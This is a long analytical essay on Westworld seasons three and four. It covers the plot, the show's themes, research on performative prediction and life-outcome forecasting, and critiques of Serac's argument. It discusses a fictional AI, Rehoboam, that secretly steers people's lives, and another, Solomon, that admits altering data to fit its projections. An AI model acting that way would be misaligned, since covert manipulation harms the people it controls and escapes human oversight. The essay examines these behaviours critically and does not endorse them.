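# Westworld Seasons Three and Four: Rehoboam and AI That Steers Human Society

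## The story of seasons three and four

*Westworld* is an American science-fiction series that ran on HBO from 2016 to 2022. Jonathan Nolan and Lisa Joy, who also ran the show, adapted it from Michael Crichton's 1973 film about a theme park whose robots start killing the customers. The first two seasons take place mostly inside the park. The third, which aired from March to May 2020, moves to a future Los Angeles where an AI called Rehoboam forecasts people's lives and quietly arranges them. In the fourth, which aired in the summer of 2022, androids rule, and humans act out parts that androids have written for them. Critics, scholars and lawyers have since drawn on both seasons in arguments about real algorithms, and those arguments are hard to judge without knowing the story.

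The park is a copy of the Old West owned by a company called Delos. Androids known as hosts play the locals, such as a rancher's daughter, a saloon madam and gunslingers. Each host repeats a scripted routine, called a loop, and can improvise only within strict limits. Visitors pay high prices, mostly to have sex with hosts or kill them, while the hosts' programming stops them from killing visitors or realizing that they live in a game, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Westworld*. When a host dies, technicians repair its body, wipe its memory and send it back to start again. Eventually memories of earlier lives come back to some of the hosts, who murder the man behind the park and start an uprising, according to WBUR's *The Popularity Of 'Westworld' Points To Our Anxiety About AI* (2018). Delos has also secretly recorded its visitors for years, in enough detail to map their minds, and in season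 three people are willing to kill for that data.

### Season three

Dolores Abernathy, the rancher's daughter, is the oldest host in the park and a leader of the uprising. By the start of season three, she has escaped to Los Angeles in the 2050s with a handful of "pearls", the cores that hold hosts' minds. Under a false name, she gets close to Liam Dempsey Jr., the public face of Incite, a data company that his late father co-founded. Incite owns Rehoboam and supplies it with personal data. Liam knows little about the machine, but his father's old partner, Engerraund Serac, understands it. Serac is secretly the richest man on Earth. Dolores extracts Serac's name and replaces Liam's head of security with a host, but a gunfight leaves her wounded in the street, where a stranger stops to help.

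The stranger is Caleb Nichols, a former soldier who works in construction and commits petty crimes to get by. Helping Dolores makes him a target too. She saves his life and then shows him the file Rehoboam keeps on him. The system predicts that he will kill himself within about a decade, so it keeps him out of better jobs. Caleb joins her against Serac.

Serac is trying to buy Delos to get the recordings of its visitors, which Dolores has locked behind an encryption key. To stop her, he recruits Maeve Millay, the former saloon madam and the one host who can match Dolores in a fight. He offers to reunite Maeve with her daughter, who survives in the Sublime, a virtual world where many hosts' minds took refuge at the end of season two. Dolores has copied her own mind into several other host bodies to serve as her allies. One copy impersonates Charlotte Hale, a Delos executive, and runs the company.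 Another has replaced Incite's security chief.

In the fifth episode, "Genre", Liam gives up his private key, and the copy posing as his security chief uses it to open Rehoboam's records. Everyone on the planet then receives their own file, including Rehoboam's forecast for them. Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 3 Recap* lists riots, murders and suicides in the chaos that follows.

Dolores and Caleb then travel to a facility in Mexico where Serac holds "outliers", the people Rehoboam can neither predict nor control. Caleb learns there that he was once an outlier and that Serac's staff altered his memory. The facility also houses Solomon, an AI that Serac's brother Jean-Mi built before Rehoboam. Caleb asks Solomon for a strategy to defeat Serac and receives it moments before Dolores, who is losing a fight with Maeve, sets off an electromagnetic pulse that disables both hosts and Solomon.

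In the finale, Caleb fits Dolores's pearl into a new body, and they head for Incite to load Solomon's drive into Rehoboam. Serac captures Dolores on the way and connects her to Rehoboam to search her mind for the Delos data. He finds nothing and orders the system to erase her. Maeve hears whispering and realises that Serac has all along been repeating words that Rehoboam feeds him through a hidden earpiece. Dolores wins Maeve over with the last of her memory. Maeve kills Serac's guards and wounds him, and Solomon's program passes control of Rehoboam to Caleb, who tells the machine to delete itself.

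Nobody in the finale can be sure that this was a rescue. Serac has just displayed a forecast in which humanity dies out within decades if Solomon's plan goes ahead. Bernard Lowe, a host who has spent the season trying to stop Dolores, thinks Rehoboam had only delayed a collapse that was coming anyway. The copy of Dolores in Charlotte Hale's body had grown attached to the real Hale's family, and she blames Dolores for their deaths in a car bombing by Serac. In the season's closing scenes, she is in Dubai with hundreds of machines for making hosts and a host replica of William, a violent regular at the park who had become a powerful figure in Delos.

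### Season four

Seven years later, the copy in Hale's body (called Hale below) is replacing senior American officials with hosts, and William's replica is her enforcer. Caleb has a wife and a young daughter, Frankie. When hosts come to kill him, Maeve stops them, and their investigation leads to a new Delos park modelled on the Roaring Twenties. Hale is using the park to infect visitors with a parasite that makes them obey commands carried by sound. Maeve and Caleb abduct her, but during the escape William's replica fatally wounds Maeve, who sets off explosives that destroy them both.

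Caleb wakes up thinking that no time has passed, but 23 years have gone by and he is dead. Hale keeps rebuilding him as a host, and this is copy number 278. He is in New York, where she now controls every human. This reverses the park's old arrangement, with humans on loops and hosts enjoying the city.

That revelation, in the fourth episode, also explains a plot that had seemed unrelated. Christina, who looks exactly like Dolores, writes stories for background characters in video games at a company named Olympiad Entertainment. A man keeps phoning to accuse her of controlling his life, and then jumps to his death in front of her. By the fifth episode, Christina has discovered that he was right and that the city's inhabitants live out the stories she writes.

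Some humans have broken free of the hosts' control. They are called "outliers", as in season three, but the term no longer has anything to do with forecasting. A band of them, including the adult Frankie, is fighting Hale. Bernard joins them after two decades in the Sublime, where he worked through possible futures, almost all of which ended in the world's destruction. They dig Maeve out of the desert and repair her.

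Christina and William's replica then bring down Hale's order. Christina makes Olympiad's employees wreck the offices and erase the stories. The real William persuades his replica that humans are destructive at heart, and the replica kills Hale, Maeve and Bernard. He also sets the tower that transmits Hale's commands so that it turns people against one another, and humans and hosts kill each other across the world. Drones revive Hale, who finds a message that Bernard recorded for her before he died. She destroys William's replica at the Hoover Dam, which houses the servers that hold the Sublime, uploads Dolores's mind to the Sublime, and then destroys her own core. Christina is revealed to be Dolores, running as a program without her memories, and never had a body in the city. With both humans and hosts heading for extinction, Dolores begins one last simulation, which opens in a reconstruction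 of the original park, to see whether any conscious life can do better.

### The name "Rehoboam"

In the Bible, Rehoboam is a king, the son of Solomon and grandson of David. Den of Geek's *Westworld*, published while season three was running, argues that the writers must have picked the name for a reason. In the passage from 1 Kings that the article quotes, the people ask their new king to lighten the hard labour his father had imposed. He promises to make it heavier, and most of the kingdom breaks away under a returned exile, Jeroboam. The article casts Dolores as Jeroboam, a popular rebel whose challenge would split the realm and leave both halves weaker. At the season's premiere, Bustle's *Rehoboam From 'Westworld' Has Biblical Roots That Hint At Dolores' Downfall* had already taken the name as a clue to how her story would end. Both guesses were roughly right, although a harsh king and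 a revolt would fit most of the ways the season could have ended.

Nolan has given a different origin for Rehoboam's name. The news site Insider asked him about it in April 2020, and Winter Is Coming's *Westworld* (2020) reported his reply that, despite nine years of Catholic school, he was "ashamed to say" the Bible had nothing to do with it. The name was a homage to *Stand on Zanzibar*, John Brunner's 1968 novel about an overpopulated near future, and in particular to Shalmaneser, a giant corporation's supercomputer that is also named after an ancient king.

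This explains where the idea came from better than it explains the name's role in the show. Shalmaneser was the name of several Assyrian kings, one of whom attacks the northern kingdom of Israel in the Bible, so the homage also leads indirectly to scripture. Winter Is Coming pointed out that "Genre" reveals the earlier versions of the system were Saul, David and Solomon, so someone on the writing staff put the names in biblical order. The critics' reading can stand as an interpretation of the finished season, but the computer itself derives from Brunner's corporate planning machine.

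### What Nolan and Joy wanted from season three

According to Perry, in *Aaron Paul, class war and Common People*, the show's creators pitched HBO the move to the outside world straight after pitching the pilot, so it was not a response to the viewers who had given up on the meandering second season. The creators had always seen the series as a story about people who discover that they are trapped, and escape was the natural next step.

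The showrunners imagined humans trapped in loops. Robert Ford, the park's creator, tells a host that people live in "loops as tight and as closed as the hosts do", a line that Insights' *Determinisim vs free will in Westworld* discusses alongside the events of season three. In Winter Is Coming's *Westworld showrunners tease a fresh start for season 3* (2018), Joy recalled hearing from viewers who had made the connection to their own cycles of violence or addiction. Just before the new season began, the showrunners told Variety in a video that human lives in the show's future, and perhaps in the present, are not so different from the lives of hosts. Gizmodo's *Westworld's Creators Preview What to Expect in the Third Season* summarised the video and added its own comment about workers serving out their roles under late capitalism.

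Season three adds a machine that keeps people in their loops. Nolan called this "algorithmic determinism", and his everyday example was what he called the Netflix effect, in which software uses what someone has watched to choose what to offer next. At Comic-Con in 2019 he asked the audience to imagine the same thing applied to a whole life. In Entertainment Weekly's *Westworld showrunner*, an interview given before the season, he said that broadcast television at least exposed people to things they would not have chosen. He said a service built around the first thing a person liked keeps offering more of it, and habit and technology then reinforce each other.

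In the same interview, Nolan conceded that these systems "really don't work" yet, since people do not watch only what a platform recommends or buy only what it advertises. He thought this was the only reason people weren't terrified. The warning in season three therefore depends on prediction getting much better, which Nolan offered as a guess.

Nolan was more confident about the setting. Season three's future was meant to extend the present in a straight line for thirty years, with technology advancing and the gap between rich and poor still widening. "Dystopias don't look like dystopias," he said in SYFY WIRE's clip *Westworld's Jonathan Nolan on building the present-based future of S3*, and the production avoided the look of *Blade Runner*. The straight line fits the clean towers and the app people use to hire one another for crimes. It fits Rehoboam less well, because a single private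 machine that shapes almost everybody's prospects is a much bigger jump than thirty more years of recommendation software.

Class was the other half of the plan. Nolan told Perry that Dolores is surprised to find an underclass in the human world, and Thandiwe Newton, who plays Maeve, had always taken the hosts to stand for the exploited. *Deus Ex* (2020) describes the AI-run society as, in concept, "a brilliant expansion" of this theme, because the only difference between hosts and humans had been that hosts were marked as disposable, and now most humans turned out to be living in much the same way. But it found the result on screen no more engrossing than what had come before, even though the show now provided answers at least once an episode.

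Reviews of both seasons were mixed to favourable, and Metacritic scored each at 64 out of 100. A common complaint was that the show was hard to follow; *Westworld Season 3 Is Hard Reset That Feels Like a Long Con* (Berman, 2020) called it "as frustratingly opaque as ever". The average American audience for a first broadcast fell from about 810,000 in season three to about 350,000 in season four. Across all platforms, according to Engadget's *HBO cancels sci-fi drama 'Westworld' after four seasons*, viewership fell from roughly 12 million for the first season to 4 million for the last, which had cost $160 million. HBO cancelled the series in November 2022 (Veltman, 2022, *HBO cancels the sci-fi series 'Westworld'*), before Nolan and Joy could make the fifth season they had planned as the ending. Warner is developing a new *Westworld* film with a script by David Koepp, according to 新浪娱乐's *《西部世界》宣布拍新电影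 大卫·凯普编剧* (2026), but has not disclosed the plot.

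## Forecasts that bring about what they forecast

Rehoboam forecasts how a person's life will go, and employers and others treat the person accordingly. That treatment pushes the person towards the life in the forecast, so Rehoboam rarely has to give anyone an order. Dolores explains this to Caleb in the third episode of season three, "The Absence of Field", when she shows him his file.

### Caleb's file

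Rehoboam builds a profile of each person from records. "Every purchase, job search, doctor visit, romantic choice, call, text" goes into the system, Dolores tells Caleb in a speech transcribed by The Ringer (2020). Incite's founders gave the machine everyone's data before there were privacy laws, according to /Film's *What Happened This Week On 'Westworld' Season 3*. Caleb's profile includes a conversation he had with a waitress when he was eight, on the day his mother abandoned him in a diner.

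Together the profiles make up what Dolores calls a "mirror world", a copy of society in which the system can simulate each person's future. The system updates its forecasts as events unfold. Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 3* notes that when hired killers go after Caleb, Incite's estimate of his life expectancy drops almost at once.

Rehoboam forecasts that Caleb will kill himself in 10 to 12 years, on a pier he often visits. According to CBR, the forecast is based on his mother's mental illness, his post-traumatic stress from the army and the general direction of his life. His file also includes the note "Marriage not recommended" and restricts him to manual labour and work that involves a gun. For people with better forecasts, by contrast, obstacles seem to disappear.

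Dolores tells Caleb that nobody will invest in a man who is going to kill himself, but that "by not investing, they ensure the outcome". The scene doesn't specify who "they" are. Employers might read the forecasts themselves, or the system might only give them a list of suitable candidates.

In Season Three's first episode, Caleb can't appeal against Rehoboam's prediction of how he will die because he doesn't know it exists. He knows that some system matches people to work, and he tells a friend that "they say it's a meritocracy". He asks a recruiter why he didn't get a job, then realises that he is talking to a machine.

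Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 3 Episode 3 Review* counts the line about investing among Dolores's smartest comments. Her argument is persuasive, but the show never proves it. Viewers never see a Caleb with the same history and a fair chance at a good job, and Dolores is trying to recruit him when she makes the argument. Caleb's family in season four gives her some support, since his file advised against marriage. But by then he has also read the forecast and helped lead a revolution, which could also explain why his life turned out differently.

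### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) named this pattern and defined it mathematically in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative when people act on it and so change the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank considers a loan applicant risky and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. Acting on a prediction can also make it look wrong. If police patrol the places where a model predicts crime, they may deter it.

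Standard machine learning assumes a fixed data distribution, and developers look for the model settings, written θ, that give the smallest average error on it. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model. They write D(θ) for the distribution of people and outcomes that results when somebody deploys the model with settings θ and acts on its predictions.

A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the world it has produced:

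θ_stable = the θ with the smallest average error on data from D(θ_stable)

Developers who retrain a stable model on fresh data get the same model back, so they have no reason to think that anything is wrong. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the smallest error when each candidate is scored on the world that candidate would itself produce:

θ_optimal = the θ with the smallest average error on data from D(θ)

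Suppose a system gives 1,000 similar job applicants the same forecast of their risk of long-term unemployment, and employers refuse anyone whose forecast risk is above 40%. If employers hire normally, 30% of the applicants will end up in long-term unemployment. If employers refuse them all, 90% will.

| Forecast risk | What employers do | People who end up in long-term unemployment | Average squared error |
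|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Hire them | 300 | 0.21 |
| 90% | Refuse them | 900 | 0.09 |

Both forecasts come true and are stable. The error for each person is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, where long-term unemployment counts as 1 and anything else as 0. With the 30% forecast, 300 people each add 0.7² = 0.49 and 700 each add 0.3² = 0.09, so the average over all 1,000 people is 0.21. With the 90% forecast, 900 people each add 0.1² = 0.01 and 100 each add 0.9² = 0.81, so the average is 0.09.

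The 90% forecast also has the lowest possible error, so developers who scored the system only on accuracy would choose it, and 600 more people would be out of work. Near-certain outcomes, even disastrous ones, are easier to predict than uncertain ones.

Developers could end up with a self-fulfilling forecast without choosing it. Suppose they launch the system with a mistaken forecast of 45% unemployment among applicants. Employers refuse everyone, 90% of the applicants end up unemployed, and retraining raises the forecast to 90%, where it stays. The new data wouldn't show that a forecast of 30% could also have come true. To find that out, somebody would have to hire some of the "risky" applicants despite the forecast.

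In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) traces the problem of forecasts that influence their own outcomes to 1928, when the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because people's reactions to a public forecast can make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that some forecasts match the outcomes they influence. Perdomo proved that algorithms can find such forecasts efficiently, however people respond to them, as long as the outcomes stay within a fixed range.

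Such forecasts can still be very bad. Perdomo constructs a case in which a model's forecasts agree with the outcomes on every check but explain none of the variation in them. That model has the largest possible error, while the harmful forecast in the invented example has the smallest, so neither agreement with the outcomes nor low error shows that a forecast has helped people. One remedy is to change the score so that it penalises the system for each person who ends up unemployed. The 30% forecast would then easily score best.

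Morgenstern's worry applies to Rehoboam too. Its forecasts about Caleb come true while other people act on them and he can't see them. Once he reads his own forecast, he stops living the life it predicted.

### Advertisers, human rights and personal assistants

Beth Elderkin of Gizmodo asked her colleague Shoshana Wodinsky, who covers data collection, how much of this already exists. Wodinsky described companies that track abandoned online shopping carts, keywords in emails and location data, and said they want to sell something 99 per cent of the time. The nearest thing to Caleb's file was a "desirability score", which some marketers calculate from details such as education, income and criminal history. Wodinsky also cited Chinese trials of a social credit system, in which a bad score could limit someone's access to jobs and trains.

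The comparison between Rehoboam and marketing holds for data gathering but weakens after that. A marketer's score affects which advertisements a person sees, and a bad guess loses the marketer a sale. Elderkin also describes Rehoboam as predetermining people's entire futures, which is more than the episode establishes. The system greatly narrows Caleb's choices, but he still joins a revolution.

Sarah Zarmsky gave a legal reading of the show in 2021 in *International Law and Popular Culture Symposium*, a series on the law blog Opinio Juris. She starts with the right to privacy in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbid arbitrary interference. The use of personal data is arbitrary unless it has free and informed consent or another legitimate basis in law. Zarmsky finds no consent in *Westworld*, and takes people's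 violent reaction to their files as a sign that they had no idea what was happening to their data.

Serac could reply that he had a "legitimate aim", saving humanity from itself. Zarmsky doubts that a human rights court would accept an aim that vague. The objection is fair, though preventing mass death is not an improper aim. A court might well spend more time on whether Serac needed to control everybody's career to achieve it, and whether the harm was proportionate.

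Zarmsky also argues that Rehoboam discriminates, because it restricts people on grounds such as social class and judges them by the groups they belong to. It interferes with freedom of expression and the free development of personality by limiting what people can become. Incite's executives never carry out the human rights checks that the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights expect of companies. Those principles are not a treaty, so on their own they would give Caleb little legal basis to sue.

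Some of Zarmsky's criticism goes beyond what the show establishes. Caleb's file holds very specific facts about him, and the show doesn't explain how Rehoboam weighs them against facts about people like him, so the charge of stereotyping is a guess. Zarmsky also suggests that human rights law may not exist in this world, or that everyone ignores it. But Dolores says privacy laws came after Incite took the data, and a promotional website for the fictional company described a Privacy Act of 2039. The show therefore depicts a law that came too late, which is arguably closer to real experience than a world without any law.

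Nicholas Zinner's essay *Rehoboam by Accident* (2026), which credits "Beacon Bot" as co-author, applies the comparison to personal AI assistants. It is about Personal Intelligence, a feature Google introduced in January 2026 that lets people connect its Gemini assistant to their email, photos, YouTube and search history. Google gave an example of how the feature might go wrong. Gemini could infer from hundreds of photos of a man at a golf course that he loves golf, when he is only there because he loves his son. Google's solution is for the man to tell Gemini that he doesn't like golf.

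Zinner replies that he can only correct a conclusion he knows about. If the assistant concludes that he would rather stay close to home, it might suggest fewer trips without mentioning why, and he might then take fewer. This is a small-scale case of performative prediction, a term Zinner uses.

But the man chose to connect his accounts and can plan a holiday without Gemini, whereas Caleb never agreed to anything and needs an employer to hire him. Dolores doesn't say in her speech whether employers consult Rehoboam's predictions, but Zinner writes that they do. The parallel would be much closer if employers or insurers could see an assistant's inferences about its user.

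### Forecasting a single life

These comparisons mostly assume that a machine could forecast a life, but Ryan Britt's *Westworld Season 3 is just a lazier version of Isaac Asimov's Foundation* does not. In Asimov's novels, the mathematician Hari Seldon uses a science called psychohistory to forecast the fall of a galactic empire. According to Britt, psychohistory needs about 75 billion people, works over roughly three generations, and fails if the population knows about it. It can forecast the behaviour of masses but not of any one person. Serac has one planet and less than thirty years of data, but he tries to predict everybody individually. In Britt's view, he also keeps telling people about it, and he houses the computer in "a giant public building".

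Psychohistory is also fictional, so breaking its rules proves nothing about real forecasting. But the complaint about masses and individuals is still a good one, because accidents in individual lives tend to cancel out in a large population. This is why an insurer can estimate how many customers will crash next year without knowing which ones.

Researchers have directly tested whether individual lives can be predicted. The best-known result came out on 30 March 2020, the day after "The Absence of Field" aired. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict the lives of children born in large American cities around 2000. The teams had 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, gathered between the child's birth and age nine.

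The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the household had been evicted or faced material hardship, and whether a parent had been laid off or had taken job training. They received the actual outcomes for half the families to train their models. Rehoboam would have no such data for events that have not yet happened to anyone.

Even so, the teams did badly. The organisers scored them by R², where 1 means a perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing the average for everyone. The best models reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well. The teams' predictions were much closer to one another than to the truth, and the largest errors tended to fall on the unusual cases that a forecaster would want to get right, such as families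 that did face eviction.

The challenge covered only six outcomes, so in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict 484 outcomes from the same study. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. The typical gain over a single-variable model was 0.01.

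A few outcomes were much easier to predict, including the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). Outcomes about parents were also more predictable than outcomes about teenagers, so an adult like Caleb may be easier to predict than these children were. Cantrell and colleagues used established methods and leave open how much newer ones would help.

More data might also help, and the Netherlands has more than most countries. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to predict which Dutch adults would have a child within three years. Some teams trained their models on government records of about 4 million people, while others used a survey of fewer than 1,400.

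The score was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the people who had a child and wrongly names fewer who didn't. The best model scored 0.59 with the government records and 0.76 with the survey. Part of that gap came from births being more common in the survey sample, but the huge government dataset still didn't give better predictions after the researchers adjusted for this. The survey included a question about whether people intended to have children, and the answer to that question alone scored 0.64. Rehoboam's designers might have learned more from a few direct questions than from a record of every purchase, although they also had people's calls and texts.

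Newer methods made no difference in the Dutch contest, where a language model and a specialised neural network each scored 0.57. Sivak and colleagues also simulated the luck involved in conception and pregnancy. They estimated that a model that perfectly captured everything except this luck would score only about 0.86 to 0.96, so better data and methods could improve the forecasts but not make them certain.

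Language models have done better elsewhere. In *LifeSentence* (2026), a language model read part of a person's life history and predicted the next major event and the age at which it would happen. It got both right 35.3% of the time, three times the rate of the best competing deep-learning model. This progress makes "nobody can predict lives" too strong a conclusion. But the model was still wrong about two times in three when forecasting a single event, and Rehoboam has to get a long chain of them right.

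Suicide, which Rehoboam forecasts for Caleb, is particularly hard to predict. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, reviewed 53 studies covering 35 million records and concluded that the algorithms were too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who should get treatment. The main problem is that suicide is rare. In a general population where 1 person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, about 1 in 1,000 of the people flagged by a fairly good algorithm would die by suicide that year.

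Caleb's risk is higher than average, and a forecast covering ten years or more has longer to come true. But even at a base rate of 2%, typical of people who have just left hospital after self-harm, the share of forecasts that come true rises only to 17%. An employer who rejected everyone with such a forecast would be wrong about most of them.

None of this quite rules Rehoboam out, because the researchers in these studies had no power over the people whose lives they were predicting, whereas Rehoboam does. In the invented example, the error fell from 0.21 to 0.09 because employers stopped hiring the applicants, even though no one had learned anything new about them. A system that controls access to work could get very good at forecasting who will be out of work, but a death on a particular pier ten years away would be much harder to forecast.

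## Serac's case for managing humanity

Engerraund Serac believes that only Rehoboam is keeping the human race alive. He never sets out his reasoning in one place, but over season three his speeches amount to an argument with four premises:

1. Left alone, humanity will destroy itself.
2. Rehoboam can foresee the collapse and prevent it.
3. Preventing it justifies controlling people in secret and confining the outliers.
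4. Well-meaning humans direct the system.

If all four premises were true, Caleb would have done something monstrous when he told Rehoboam to delete itself. The series gives some grounds for each premise, but also reasons to doubt it.

### Paris and the forecasts of collapse

Serac was a child in 2025 when a nuclear disaster destroyed Paris and killed everyone he knew except his brother, Jean-Mi. Serac said that God had abandoned them. Jean-Mi replied that God had never existed, and the brothers set out to build a god. *Westworld y el canon conservador* (Barría-Rodríguez, 2021) describes how they first tried their machine on financial markets, with a billionaire's backing, and then moved on to human lives.

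In *Westworld, Seasons 2-3*, Faucheux (2021) calls Serac's plot "cartoonish at best". The show never explains what happened to Paris, and Faucheux mocks the idea that eliminating violent criminals would keep European capitals safe. The mockery is a little unfair, because Serac also controls heads of state. In "Genre", he threatens to wreck Brazil's currency and remove its president unless the president restrains a violent regional movement.

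The bigger gap in Serac's argument is the step from one destroyed city to the end of the species. He supports it with forecasts from his own machines, which nobody outside Incite can check. The machines' success at predicting markets doesn't show that they can predict extinction. A market forecast can be tested within days, but a forecast of extinction may take decades to test, and Serac acts on it long before then. If the world survives, he can credit Rehoboam, but the world would also survive if it had never been in danger.

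The forecast that Serac displays in the finale is also suspect because it comes from Rehoboam, the system that Solomon's plan would overthrow. Season four partly supports him, since humans are close to extinction about thirty years later, but hosts cause this. Seven years after Rehoboam's deletion, the United States still has a government, which Hale infiltrates, and Caleb is raising a daughter.

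The riots that leave the city burning at the end of season three are poor evidence of what people do when nobody is steering them, although Barría-Rodríguez takes the ending as confirmation that humanity collapses without a guardian. Abigail Nussbaum points out in *Deus Ex* that Dolores funded and directed much of the violence as cover for her attempts to reach Rehoboam.

The best evidence for the second premise comes from Solomon in "Passed Pawn". When Caleb and Dolores question Solomon, it says that the world collapsed in all of its projections until Serac began removing outliers. After that, crime, hunger and want fell around the world.

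Solomon also admits that when its projections did not fit the data, the data had to change. An analyst can make a statistical model fit better by dropping outliers, which are data points far from the others. Serac did the same with people. Suppose a system forecasts 950 people in 1,000 correctly, and its owner locks up the other 50. Its record on everyone still free is now perfect, although its forecasting hasn't improved.

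Hunger may have fallen, but the only evidence viewers get is Solomon's claim. In *Westworld, Season 3 (2020)*, Sauve has trouble seeing Serac as a monster but still complains that there is "no baseline depiction of the world under Rehoboam". The show does depict wars, rampant inequality and people without healthcare, and Nussbaum asks why these persist in a world run by an AI for humanity's protection. Nussbaum suggests that an unequal society may be easier to control and that wars may use up violent young men who have no money. Either answer would make Serac's order much harder to defend, and the show's writers adopt neither.

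Rehoboam's judgements of individuals are also unreliable. Serac realises that Hale is a host partly because she recorded a message for her son during a crisis, which the real Hale would never have done, according to Rehoboam's analysis. His conclusion is correct but the premise is false, since, as Nussbaum noticed, an earlier flashback shows the real Hale doing that.

Serac could accept Bernard's view that Rehoboam only delayed the collapse and still defend his work, since a few more decades for billions of people would be worth a great deal. But he promised more than a delay, and he seems to know the system is falling short. He wants the Delos recordings because he hopes they will let him control the people Rehoboam cannot.

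### Outliers and reconditioning

Rehoboam manages most people by narrowing their options, but this doesn't work on outliers. Barría-Rodríguez lists murderers and extremists among them, but also addicts, the poor, people with schizophrenia and people who ask the powerful too many questions. Serac's brother, Jean-Mi, was also an outlier, and Serac had him confined.

Serac's staff hold outliers in hidden facilities like the one in Mexico. Patients wear augmented-reality goggles during a treatment that makes them doubt their identity, their purpose and what is real. The staff can then remake them and send them back into society. Records can also change. William is alive in a private clinic when Bernard tells him the system lists him as dead.

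Reconditioning works on about 10 percent of patients, according to The Ringer's *The Host Revolution on ‘Westworld’ Will Be Led by a Human* (2020). Serac keeps the rest unconscious in cold storage, much as the park stored its decommissioned hosts. TV Insider's *‘Westworld’ Reveals the Truth About Caleb’s Past in Episode 7 (RECAP)* puts the number of stored patients in the thousands. The Ringer asks why he doesn't kill them. The Daily Dot describes a recording he made for Jean-Mi that may partly explain why. In it, Serac talks of keeping outliers in stasis until genetic editing can restore them, so he may sincerely see the freezers as a hospital. But Solomon counts it as a benefit that outliers in storage have no children, and Faucheux calls the whole project eugenic.

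Outliers were hard to find because the system couldn't predict them. Solomon solved this by using some of them to round up the others through Rico, a crime app that resembles an app for odd jobs.

Caleb was one of the hunters. He and his friend Francis left the army after a drone strike killed most of their unit in Crimea. Incite reconditioned them and used Rico to send them after other outliers. One man they captured worked for the company that made the drugs soldiers take to dull their emotions and memories. When he told Caleb the truth about the facility, Rico offered each friend a bounty for killing the other, and Caleb shot Francis first. Serac's staff then gave Caleb a false memory in which the captive was a Russian insurgent and other insurgents killed Francis.

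This history casts doubt on Solomon's claim about crime. Incite was commissioning kidnappings and killings while its machine reported that crime was falling, and the figures probably left out Incite's own crimes. The 10 percent success rate also looks doubtful, because Caleb, the successful patient viewers know best, goes on to delete Rehoboam.

Barría-Rodríguez finds a precedent for Rico in James Madison, who wanted a constitution that would set competing interests and factions against one another. Rico, Solomon's scheme, does the same with criminal outliers. But Madison also wanted to check the people in power, and Rico places no check on Serac.

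Barría-Rodríguez describes Serac's outlook as radically paternalist, meaning that he restricts people's freedom for what he says is their own good. This fits his treatment of people like Caleb, whose file advises against marriage, but it fits the freezers less well, because Serac puts outliers there mainly to protect everyone else. Protecting others can justify confinement, as when a state quarantines a person who has done nothing wrong. But a quarantine normally has a known danger, a time limit and some way to appeal, and Serac's detention of outliers has none of these. Zarmsky doubts that saving humanity counts as a "legitimate aim" in law, but the lack of these conditions is a more basic problem.

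Barría-Rodríguez poses the dilemma as Serac sees it. If your AI predicted that outliers would bring down the world, would you act or let it collapse? Most people would probably act, but the question assumes that the prediction is right. By working in secret, Serac prevents anyone else from checking it.

### Whose order is it?

Political readings of Rehoboam differ over what kind of order it protects. Barría-Rodríguez sees Rehoboam as the ultimate machine of counter-revolution and groups Serac with three thinkers who feared disorder. Thomas Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century that if people each follow their own idea of good and evil, they will end up at war, so they should obey a power that can protect them. Edmund Burke, a critic of the French Revolution, thought people were fit for liberty only to the extent that they could restrain their appetites. His contemporary Joseph de Maistre,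 a royalist, hoped for a return to stability that would be the opposite of a revolution.

Hobbes is the best match for Serac's case, although his subjects know whom they are obeying. Burke fits less well because, as Barría-Rodríguez also notes, conservatives since Burke have distrusted attempts to build society from above on a single plan. The philosopher Roger Scruton, on whom Barría-Rodríguez draws, held that knowledge is scattered through society and no individual owns it. Serac might answer that Rehoboam has collected it all, but some knowledge, such as how Caleb would do in a good job, doesn't exist until people act.

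Barría-Rodríguez's hardest question is whether the people Rehoboam fails have a right to destroy an order that serves everyone else. When Dolores released the files, half of humanity got no bad news. Nussbaum also thinks the show should have faced this question, and asks whether Rehoboam is any less fair than a society in which privilege depends on race or rich parents. Both are right that Dolores never consults the people who were doing well. But those people hadn't agreed to Rehoboam either, and doing well under it gives them no right to keep thousands of others frozen.

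Faucheux thinks the order serves capital and reads season three as being about "decadent, unfettered, nepotistic capitalism", in which data collection helps to get the most labour out of people and meritocracy is an illusion. Much in the show supports this. Incite is a private company, the police work as mercenaries for anyone who can pay, and Delos survives a massacre in its own park with little harm beyond concern about its share price. Serac fits the reading less well, because he is already the richest person on Earth and wants control, and he freezes thousands of potential workers. The two scholars can disagree this much because Incite is a company doing the work of a state.

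Rice Media's *What Westworld Teaches Us About Singapore's Blind Spots* is more willing to acknowledge the benefits of Incite's rule. The production filmed much of its future city in Singapore, and the article compares Incite's rule to what the writer Cherian George called the "air-conditioned nation", where citizens accept fewer civil liberties in return for comfort and order. Many people would accept that trade, and the article, written during the Covid-19 pandemic, describes a temptation to hand over any amount of data if it would stop the virus. Barría-Rodríguez also compares Serac to Singapore's former prime minister Lee Kuan Yew, who said in 1986 that the country had progressed because the government interfered in citizens' private lives.

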